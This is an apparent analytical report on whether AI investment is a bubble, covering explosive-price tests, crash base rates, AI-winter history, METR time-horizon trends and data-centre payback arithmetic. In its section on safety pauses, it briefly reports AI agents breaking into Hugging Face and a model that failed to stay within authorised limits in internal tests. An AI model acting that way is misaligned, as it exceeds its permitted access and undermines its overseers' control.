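Here y is the logarithm of the price, Δy is its change, α is a constant and u is the unexplained remainder. If β is zero, the level has no effect on the next change. If β is negative, high prices tend to fall back. If β is positive, the price rises faster the higher it gets, and economists call the price explosive. The table shows two invented shares, with log prices multiplied by 100 so that a change of 1 is a rise of about 1%.

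| Month | Steady share | Change | Accelerating share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 102 | 2 | 102 | 2 |
| 2 | 104 | 2 | 105 | 3 |
| 3 | 106 | 2 | 109.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 108 | 2 | 116.25 | 6.75 |

The steady share gains about 2% every month, so its β is zero. Each extra point on the accelerating share adds half a point to the next month's gain, so its β is 0.5. At 2% a month, the steady share would double in three years without the test indicating a bubble, because the test detects acceleration, not high prices.

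Real prices are noisy, so the estimate of β could be positive by chance. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the price follows a random walk, in which each month's price equals the last one plus an unpredictable change. The analyst divides the estimate of β by its standard error to get a test statistic, then simulates thousands of random walks to see how large that statistic gets by chance. The 5% critical value is the value that the statistic exceeds in only 5% of the simulated walks.

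One regression over several decades could miss a bubble, because the crash afterwards cancels out the acceleration. Phillips and his co-authors therefore use moving windows. For each month, they run the regression on every window that ends in that month and is longer than a set minimum, and keep the largest statistic:

BSADF(month) = largest statistic among all windows ending in that month

GSADF = largest BSADF among all months

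GSADF tests whether prices were explosive at any time, and BSADF dates each explosive episode. An episode starts in the first month when BSADF exceeds its critical value and ends when it drops back below. The method identified the well-known booms and collapses in the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2010.

The test's result can depend on how much history an analyst includes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, ran the test on monthly, inflation-adjusted values of the Nasdaq Composite, an index of all shares on the Nasdaq exchange. The largest statistic was 2.199, at the dot-com peak. This exceeded the 5% critical value of 2.175 for data from 1975 to 2005, so the dot-com boom counted as explosive. Adding twenty more years of data raised the critical value to 2.239, and the boom no longer counted as explosive.

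### Allowing for technology

Prices can also accelerate because businesses are becoming more valuable. Chen and colleagues modelled a market with no bubble, in which a new technology raises dividend growth for some years and then fades. Investors expect the extra growth, so prices rise before dividends do. In simulations based on post-war US data, the standard test wrongly detected explosive prices in 93% of samples when applied to log prices, and in all of them when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

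If those rates held in practice, the test would be nearly useless during a technology boom. Even if it detected every real bubble, its likelihood ratio would be only about 1.08 (100% ÷ 93%). But the rates may not hold, because the standard test found no explosive behavior in the Nasdaq between 2020 and 2025, although a boom like the simulated ones would almost certainly have triggered it.

To separate the effect of technology on prices from speculation, Chen and colleagues estimated how the Nasdaq moved with investment in information technology, productivity and patents during years they assumed had no bubble. They used this relationship to predict the price that technology would justify in later years, then tested the difference between the actual and predicted prices for signs of a bubble.

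For the dot-com boom, the adjustment removed a brief bubble signal in May 1996 and left one from December 1999 to March 2000. The remaining signal was significant at the 10% level but not at 5%, and it disappeared with different bubble-free years or older technology data. For 2020 to 2025, the adjusted statistic was −0.275, far below the 10% critical value of 1.810. It stayed below the critical value for all 121 choices of bubble-free years tested, although one version with nine explanatory variables was significant at 10%.

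The adjustment changed the results more for individual companies. The standard test found explosive prices in four of the seven largest US technology companies: Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. After Chen and colleagues allowed for each company's revenue and research spending per share, only Tesla of the four still showed explosive prices, but Apple now did too. The model explained only 41% of the variation in Apple's share price over 2006 to 2019, compared with at least 74% for the five companies that showed no explosive prices after the adjustment, so Apple's result may come from a poor fit.

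The method assumes that speculation does not affect the technology measures, which is hard to defend for AI. High share prices let companies raise money cheaply and spend it on servers, and the adjustment then treats that spending as a reason for high share prices. A 10% rise in information technology investment raises the predicted Nasdaq by about 23% in the relationship estimated for 2006–2019, compared with about 4% in the one for 1975–1990. From 2020 to 2025, the index was on average about 17% below its predicted level, so by this measure technology shares were cheap.

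Nvidia's revenue raises the same problem, since some of it comes from customers that Nvidia helped to fund. If every dollar of bubble adds 60 cents to the predicted value, the adjusted test can detect only the other 40. Chen and colleagues recognise that this bias makes bubbles harder to find, so they treat explosive prices that remain after the adjustment as good evidence of a bubble, but they don't treat the absence of such prices as proof that there is none.

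### Allowing for volatility

The older tests also assume that volatility is constant. AI shares swing more around earnings reports and product launches, and several large moves in a row can look like acceleration. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) introduces a test that lets volatility change over time and applies it to daily prices of the same seven companies and of TSMC, Broadcom, ASML, Micron and Palantir, which make chips, chipmaking machines or AI software.

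For 2022 to 2026, a 2011 test that assumes constant volatility found explosive prices in 11 of the 12 companies. The new test found them in six: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. Three episodes, at Alphabet, TSMC and Micron, began in September or October 2025 and were still under way when the data ended. The study found no explosive prices in the Nasdaq index as a whole, as Chen and colleagues had also found.

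Sarkar and Wells's simulations are better evidence for the new test than their argument that the older one must be wrong because it finds bubbles almost everywhere. That argument assumes bubbles are not that common. In one simulated case with constant volatility, the new test found the start of a known bubble 81% of the time and the older one 73%. When volatility changed a great deal, the rates were 66% and 62%. The new test's advantage tended to be smaller where correcting for changing volatility should have mattered more, so some of it probably comes from another change to the test. With 1,000 days of data, the new test requires a statistic of about 0.69 to declare a bubble, while the older one requires about 0.02. The higher threshold would reduce the number of bubbles found even if volatility never changed.

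The six results are also weaker than they appear. The new test uses a 10% critical value, so it would typically find about one bubble by chance among twelve shares that had none. Sarkar and Wells estimated a range for how explosive each share was, and Micron's was the only range made up entirely of explosive values. Their paper dates Nvidia's bubble inconsistently, from November 2023 to September 2024 in the text and from January to August 2024 in the charts.

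The table compares the results for the seven companies in both studies. "Yes" means that the test found explosive prices.

| Company | Chen and colleagues, standard test | Same, adjusted for technology | Sarkar and Wells, older test, 2022–26 | Same, adjusted for volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Alphabet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
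| Amazon | No | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tesla | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The four tests give conflicting results for every company, partly because they cover different periods. Sarkar and Wells found a bubble in Tesla, but they date it from June 2020 to March 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The two adjusted tests give different results for Alphabet and Nvidia because one corrects for volatility and the other for revenue. Both companies' share prices accelerated more than their volatility can explain, but perhaps not more than their revenue can.

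### Bubbles in some parts of the industry

Wang and Chen argue that it is a mistake to ask whether AI as a whole is in a bubble. They divide the industry into layers, from chips through cloud services and data centres to AI models and applications, and propose five kinds of evidence for each:

- how much of a company's business really depends on AI
- its fundamental value under several scenarios
- tests for explosive prices
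- measures of hype and share sales
- whether its spending on infrastructure can pay for itself

They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with localised bubbles. They suspect bubbles among private AI model developers with very high valuations, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They consider the leading chip and cloud companies better supported because of their large existing revenues.

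Wang and Chen base this judgement on published figures and earlier research, and ran none of the tests themselves. It also conflicts with the results of Sarkar and Wells, who found most of their bubbles among chipmakers, the layer that Wang and Chen consider relatively sound. The disagreement is hard to settle because the companies that Wang and Chen suspect most are often private, with no daily share price to test. A funding round sets a new valuation perhaps once or twice a year, on terms that outsiders rarely see. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, but they have only a few months of price history.

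### How often steep rises end in a crash

Eugene Fama, an economist known for arguing that markets use information efficiently, defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline." Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested whether such declines are predictable. They searched US data from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose shares had risen by at least 100% in two years and had beaten the overall market by at least 100 percentage points. Of the 40 cases they found, 21 crashed, meaning that shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years.

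The chance of a crash rose steeply with the size of the run-up. For comparison, Advisor Perspectives' *Is It Possible to Identify Bubbles?* (2017) reports that an industry had a 14% chance of a crash in a randomly chosen two-year period. The last column shows the likelihood ratio, which is the odds of a crash after each run-up divided by the odds in a randomly chosen two-year period.

| Gain over the market in two years | Chance of a crash in the next two | Likelihood ratio |
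|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 100% | 53% | 7 |
| 150% | 80% | 25 |

A ratio of 7 is far higher than any the explosive-price tests can support, but it is uncertain. If the 40 cases were independent, the true crash rate after a 100% run-up could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%, which puts the ratio between about 4 and 13. The uncertainty is larger than that because many cases come from the same booms. Four are computer and electronics industries in the late 1990s, and several others date from just before 1929.

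Run-ups are a poor guide to when prices will peak. In the 21 cases that crashed, prices peaked on average six months after the run-up first met the definition, after rising another 30%. Average returns after a run-up were close to the market's, because the industries that kept rising made up for those that crashed. Health-care shares, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for three more years.

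Greenwood and colleagues also found that run-ups were more likely to end in a crash when volatility had increased, companies had issued many new shares, newer companies had outperformed older ones, and prices had accelerated. Sales growth did not help predict crashes in the US data, though it helped somewhat abroad. That weakens the argument that AI companies are safe because their revenues are real. The large share sales of 2026, including SpaceX's listing, match the warning sign of heavy share issuance.

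Chip shares probably met the 100% threshold at some point in 2023 or 2024, when Nvidia's price rose from about $18 to $147 in under two years. The Nasdaq did not, because it took more than two years to nearly double, and much of that gain came from a rise in the whole market. Nvidia's fall of just over 30% by mid-November 2026 was too small to count as a crash by this definition, which in any case applies to industries, not single companies.

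### From falling prices to falling investment

A funding downturn can begin months after share prices crash, as it did in the dot-com bust. The Nasdaq Composite peaked in March 2000 and had lost about half its value by the end of that year. Yet 2000 was a record year for US venture capital, at roughly $105 billion. The total fell to about $40 billion in 2001 and a little over $20 billion in 2002, a fall of around 80% from 2000. American businesses kept increasing their spending on computers, communications equipment and software until late 2000, about nine months after share prices peaked. That spending then fell for about two years, though by a much smaller percentage than venture capital.

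Yearly venture totals reached a record in 2000 and showed no decline until the 2001 figures came out, nearly two years after share prices peaked. Price tests could have warned earlier. The standard test gives its main signal in November 1999, four months before the peak. Sarkar and Wells's test dates the start of the bubble to April 1995, almost five years before the peak, and a warning then would be a false alarm in a three-year forecast.

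Investment also lagged prices in the 2020s. The Nasdaq reached its low in October 2022, but corporate investment in AI was lower in 2023 than in 2022. Shares can fall without a downturn in funding, as they did in the DeepSeek scare of early 2025.

The largest technology companies depend less on selling shares than dot-com start-ups did, so a fall in share prices should affect them more slowly than it affects the neoclouds. If total spending followed the October 2026 peak in Nvidia's shares with the same delay as in 2000, it would start to fall in mid-2027.

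## Technical progress measured against promises

Share prices can fall for many reasons, but histories of AI usually blame its winters on disappointment with the technology. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes a cycle in which researchers announce breakthroughs and predict rapid progress, governments and companies pay for more, and the money dries up when progress stalls. The last step needs a correction, because funding has also collapsed while the technology was still improving. Funders react to the gap between what someone promised them and what they received:

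gap = promised result − delivered result

The gap between promises and progress has no unit of measurement, but it is often clear whether it is growing or shrinking. A field can keep its funding for decades with modest abilities if it promises little, but it can lose that funding even while improving quickly if its promises grow faster. For example, the National Research Council credits the Stanford Research Institute's Shakey robot project with lasting advances in planning and machine vision, yet the project drew heavy criticism once its funder's expectations changed.

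### Expert systems and Lisp machines

An expert system had two parts. One was a set of rules that engineers wrote down after interviewing specialists, such as "if the order includes a disk drive but no controller, add a controller". The other was an inference engine, a general program that applied the rules. It could start from known facts and apply rules until nothing new followed, or start from a possible conclusion and look for facts to support it.

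Expert systems worked well where specialists could state what they knew and the facts seldom changed. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) lists the successes that started the boom. R1 configured minicomputers for Digital Equipment Corporation, DENDRAL worked out chemical structures, and PROSPECTOR identified deposits of valuable metals. By 1985 companies were investing about $1 billion a year, and IBM, General Electric and General Motors were building systems for their own use.

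The systems were also brittle, becoming unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. Mitchell attributes this to common sense that the specialists used without noticing and so never mentioned to the engineers. Because the programs could not learn, someone had to write new rules whenever the world changed, and maintenance became a large expense. Many start-ups sold "shells", inference engines with no rules in them, although collecting the rules was the costly part.

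Even a system that worked might save its owner little. Senator points out that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job. If diagnosis took up 10% of the working day, a program that did it perfectly and instantly would let the doctor see only about 11% more patients.

Symbolics, Lisp Machine Incorporated and Texas Instruments sold Lisp machines, which were built to run AI programs quickly and came with excellent programming tools. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger market, so they could spread the cost of each new design over more customers. If a design costs $50 million, a company that sells 2,000 machines must recover $25,000 on each, while one that sells 50,000 needs only $1,000. By 1987, when the market for Lisp machines collapsed, they worked as well as ever, but buyers could do the same work on ordinary workstations for far less.

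Expert systems remained in use after the 1987 crash. Innovative Applications of AI, a conference that began in 1989, accepted only systems already in use. Senator counted "expert" in the titles of six of its 30 papers that year, eight of 21 in 1991, and one of 19 in 1992. Titles are a rough guide, but companies were evidently still reporting working systems in 1991. Rule processing later became a feature of Oracle's databases. An analyst who tracked only what the technology could do would have seen little wrong in 1987, but the prices of competing workstations would have been a real warning.

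Drew McDermott nearly predicted this at the 1984 panel on AI's inflated expectations. He imagined funding collapsing within five years because "autonomous vehicles fail to roll", and researchers hurriedly renaming their projects. DARPA dropped its land vehicle three years later. Mitchell, who finished her doctorate in 1990, was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

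The workstation problem would recur today if the price of AI work fell so far that expensive data centres could not earn back their cost. Prices are falling. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says its cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, beat the two-month-old GPT-6 Astra on a test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. But people may use much more AI as it gets cheaper. Senator adds that companies built the specialised AI hardware of the 1980s in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories, whereas today's hardware comes from some of the best-capitalised companies in the world.

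### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. The evaluation organisation METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, then runs AI agents on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers fit a logistic curve to each model's results, which amounts to:

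P(success on a task of length t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Task length means human working time, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

In May 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The same calculation with an earlier set of tasks had given 109 days. The new tasks also raised the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 by 55%, so changing the tasks can shift a model's estimate as much as several months of progress would.

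The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch estimates the trend at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months on Epoch's trend and every 3.7 months on OpenAI's.

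AI models are solving within months tests that were meant to last for years. When Epoch launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set in September 2026. The top score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can always solve, was 0.5% at its launch in March 2026. By September, Astra had scored 62.7% under the ARC Prize Foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's working memory.

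Companies may now be using AI to improve their models faster. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that, on well-defined tasks, the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The researchers saw nothing that would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months, though they had little confidence in that conclusion.

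Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. METR acknowledged that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano traced much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Even sceptics who attribute most of the acceleration to spending do not claim that progress has stalled, but progress that depends on spending would slow if spending did.

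Evidence of progress is strongest for work that a computer can check. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Mitchell warned in 2021 that researchers name tests after the skill they hope to measure, which leads people to expect the skill when a model passes the test.

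### Why buyers care about 80% more than 50%

A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success fails half of its 16-hour tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that when METR first measured GPT-5 in August 2025, the model's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%. A buyer who needed 80% success could so hand over only tasks less than a fifth as long. METR's curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute, but METR doesn't publish 99% figures because a few faulty tasks could distort them.

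A simple calculation shows the effect on a buyer. Suppose an employee would take T hours to do a task, and checking the agent's work takes c hours. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the employee redoes every failure, then:

time saved = p × T − c

For a two-hour task that takes half an hour to check, an agent that succeeds half the time saves 30 minutes on average, and one that succeeds 80% of the time saves 66. If checking takes an hour, the 50% agent saves nothing and the 80% agent saves 36 minutes. Work that is hard to check therefore needs a more reliable agent. The tests cover this kind of work least well.

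Buyers can get better results by learning which tasks suit an agent. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows similar variation within the company. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Overall, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

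Naam used such company data to argue that the famous charts are misleading. He found that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for impossible or ambiguous requests. Horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. An expert may be up to ten times faster, and a tenfold difference would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four.

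Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predicted. But that horizon is based on tasks that staff chose to hand over to agents, and OpenAI warned that staff may have changed the mix as models improved. If they gave agents harder work, the success rate would understate progress. Naam's figures are a better guide to what a customer gets today than to how fast the models are improving.

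### What a stall would look like

Suppose that the best model now has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. If horizons double every d months, then after m months:

horizon = 16 × 2^(m ÷ d)

The table compares the recent pace, a return to the old seven-month pace, and a near-stall in which doubling takes a year.

| Months from now | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
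| 4 | 32 hours | 24 hours | 20 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours | 35 hours | 25 hours |
| 12 | 128 hours | 52 hours | 32 hours |
| 24 | 1,024 hours | 172 hours | 64 hours |

*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 forecast, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Its reason was that companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once that share is large, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can no longer grow much faster than the total. Such a slowdown would disappoint anyone who extrapolated the recent pace, although models would still be improving as fast as they did before 2024.

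Testing a single new model would not settle which column is right. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With errors that large, a measured horizon of 60 hours after a year would be consistent with a true horizon of 128 hours or of 32. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the trend.

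Several releases are therefore necessary. The four-month pace is three doublings a year and the twelve-month pace is one. An analyst who fits a straight line to the logarithms of the measured horizons gets an estimate of the yearly rate, with this uncertainty:

standard error = σ ÷ √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

The tᵢ are the release dates in years, t̄ is their average, and σ is how far a typical measurement lies from the trend, in doublings. To distinguish three doublings a year from one with a 5% chance of error either way, the standard error must be about 0.6 or less. If measurements typically miss the trend by a factor of 1.5, the analyst needs nine releases spread evenly over a year. If they miss by a factor of 2, the analyst needs 31 releases over one year but only six over two years, so waiting helps more than measuring extra models.

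METR added more than a dozen models to its records in the year to May 2026, but many were not the best available when they came out. It also skips some important releases. An analyst would probably need to combine METR's figures with Epoch's index and company data to reach a rough verdict within a year.

A test that has become too easy can make steady progress look like a stall. A model with a 16-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take people 16 hours. If GPT-5's curve applies, success on those tasks rises to 64%, 76% and 84% as the horizon doubles to 32, 64 and 128 hours. The gains shrink from 14 points to 12 and then 8, even though the horizon doubles each time. METR needed longer tasks for this reason, but they are expensive to build, and few people will spend weeks on one so that researchers can time them.

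The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Models therefore extended their time horizons tenfold from 3 to 30 minutes far more easily than they will from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was under four minutes, may have come from this easier range. A later slowdown would not mean that researchers had run out of ideas.

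Public releases also give an incomplete record of progress, so a company that keeps its best model private may appear to have stalled. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration is hard to see in its public models and becomes clear only when unreleased ones are included.

### The record of promises

Leaders of AI companies have missed many of their own deadlines without a funding collapse. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars within a year, and several carmakers had also set 2020 as their target. None of them delivered, yet corporate investment in AI hit a record in 2021. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, and few investors in 2025 held him to that prediction. Missed promises seem to matter when funding depends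 directly on them, as it did in DARPA's speech and vehicle projects.

GPT-5 was the most prominent disappointment of the current boom. OpenAI released it in August 2025, after expectations had been building for more than two years since GPT-4. Greenblatt had thought that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by then. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump. Others were gloomier, and talk of a bubble spread that month, encouraged by a remark from Sam Altman and an MIT project's claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

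Disappointment with GPT-5 was a false signal of a downturn within a year. Capital spending and the best models' scores both rose steeply over the following twelve months. METR also later raised its estimate of GPT-5's 50% time horizon to over three and a half hours, so part of the original disappointment came from the earlier, lower estimate.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the most closely watched set of dated predictions. It describes AI systems that speed up AI research until they reach superintelligence, and it came with numerical forecasts. Commenters on tdo's post thought GPT-5 had already contradicted the forecasts. One noted that the forecast for SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. Another saw no way for the 80% horizon to reach the forecast four hours by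 the end of that year. It did not, but Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026.

| Forecast in or with *AI 2027* | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench by August 2025 | about 75% | Missed |
| 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025 | Reached in early 2026 | A few months late |
| AI doubles the speed of AI research | About 2× at Anthropic by October 2026, on METR's estimate | Several months early, according to thezvi |
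| Agents complete tasks that take people months by late 2026 | 80% success on 16-minute tasks at OpenAI, according to Naam | Far behind |

The scenario has predicted pace and test results well, but it has done badly on the everyday work that customers pay for. The evidence for the last two rows is also disputed. One relies on a redacted report and the other on company data that Naam adjusted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 after all.

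Laboratories have set their own deadlines too. OpenAI said in 2025 that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it declared the first target met, defining the intern as a system that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. A month later, its agents completed only 35% of tasks estimated to take four to eight hours when working without help. Both claims can be true, because an intern may ask for help, but OpenAI set the target, chose the definition and judged the result. DARPA's speech programme also lacked agreed tests, but there the funder judged the results.

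Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale, a document with legal weight, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress by AI. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. The statement is a warning about risk, but investors may also read it as a promise of growth. If they do, models that only keep improving at the old rate could disappoint them.

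OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is a small example of how a model can score well and still disappoint users. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes it as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants, and reports mostly negative feedback. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more to do to make its models nice to work with.

### Pauses made for safety

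Several companies slowed down in 2026 because of their models' behaviour. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It paused its most capable models again in September. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

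OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, a more capable model, because the company did not trust it, so the missing October release was not evidence of stalled progress. On 17 November, about seven weeks after news of that decision, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and reported higher scores and lower prices than for GPT-6 Astra.

A company could claim to be withholding a disappointing new model for safety, since outsiders rarely see unreleased models. Independent evaluators with access to those models can test the claim, as METR did at Anthropic. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI now allows some form of embedded evaluators. OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how well they predict text, as a possible way to track progress. Perplexity has no pass mark, so it should be less prone to the ceiling problem.

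Pauses can reduce investment even while the technology improves. For example, a developer might pay $3 billion a month for computing power under long contracts and expect a new model to bring in an extra $1 billion a month. A two-month delay would cost it $2 billion in sales, and it would still owe $6 billion for the computing power. If it depended on new investors, it might then have to raise money on worse terms. If demand exceeded supply, it could reduce the loss by using some of the idle capacity to serve existing customers.

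A lasting agreement to slow down would have a larger effect than any single delay. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for one, and had published a second essay about it by early December. Much of the spending on data centres is meant to train the next model before a rival does. If companies were confident that nobody would train a much larger model for two years, they would have less reason to order the chips for it, and this would first affect the neoclouds that borrowed to supply them.

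## Paid use and revenue measured against spending

Investors can pay for data centres for several years before customers do, but they eventually want their money back. To check whether the spending can pay for itself, an analyst estimates the yearly revenue needed to cover the equipment's cost and a return for its owners, then compares that with what customers pay.

### The payback formula

yearly revenue needed = capital × (1 ÷ useful life + required return) ÷ margin before depreciation

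The part in brackets is what the owner must recover each year for every dollar invested. A chip that lasts five years loses a fifth of its cost each year, and investors want a return on top. The margin before depreciation is the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff, before any charge for ageing equipment.

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend about $725 billion in 2026. If investors want 10% a year on that much capital and the margin is 60%, close to CoreWeave's 62%, the revenue needed depends on how long the assets last. With a five-year life, the owners must recover 30% of the capital each year, or $217.5 billion, which requires about $363 billion in annual revenue at that margin. With a three-year life, they must recover 43.3% each year, which requires about $524 billion.

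The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|
| None (5 years, 10% return, 60% margin) | 363 |
| Life of 2 years | 725 |
| Life of 3 years | 524 |
| Life of 6 years | 322 |
| Margin of 50% | 435 |
| Margin of 70% | 311 |
| Return of 5% | 302 |
| Return of 15% | 423 |

For equal percentage changes, the margin has the largest effect on the revenue needed. Cutting the margin by a tenth raises that revenue by 11%, while cutting chips' useful life by a tenth raises it by 7%. But chip life matters most in practice, because estimates of it range from two to six years, and estimates of the margin vary much less.

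The formula is deliberately rough, and two of its simplifications make the target too high. It counts a return on the full sum every year, even after the owner has recovered part of it. Treating the capital like a loan with equal yearly payments gives $319 billion for five years and $486 billion for three. The formula also assumes all the money goes on chips. If 40% went on buildings that last 20 years, roughly the split at Alphabet, the totals would be $290 billion and $387 billion. Some of that 40% pays for networking equipment that wears out sooner, so the true figures lie between these totals and the all-chip ones.

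The target is too low for two other reasons. Wang and Chen point out that payback also depends on utilisation, the share of time the equipment earns money. If customers rent only 70% of the capacity, the hourly price must be 43% higher to bring in the same revenue. The formula also covers only one year of building. If the four companies spent $725 billion every year, the annual revenue needed would grow by $363 billion each year until the oldest chips were retired, then level off at about $1.8 trillion.

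### Why people disagree about chip life

A chip can keep working for years after it stops being worth buying. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that AI chips are useful for only two to three years because Nvidia releases better ones so often. He estimated that the largest companies, which spread the cost of chips over a longer period, would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

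The companies disagree about how long their servers will last. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years. These choices change reported profit but not cash, and they don't show how long the chips will earn money.

An old chip is worth running for a long time if electricity is the only cost considered. One that draws a kilowatt, including cooling, costs about 8 cents an hour to power at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it rents for $2 an hour, the rental price could fall by more than 90% before the owner would switch it off. But an owner with a fixed supply of power could instead replace it with a chip that does several times as much work on the same electricity. Owners therefore retire chips sooner when power is short, and keep them longer when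 replacements are hard to get.

Chips are scarce at present, which favours the longer estimates of their useful life. CoreWeave's chief executive said in late 2025 that a batch of three-year-old chips had been rented again at 95% of the original price, and the company raised its prices twice in 2026. Demand was strong at the time. If it weakened, rents for old chips would probably fall first, and chips expected to earn money for five years might do so for only three. The revenue needed each year to cover their cost would then rise just as actual revenue was falling short.

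### What AI companies report earning

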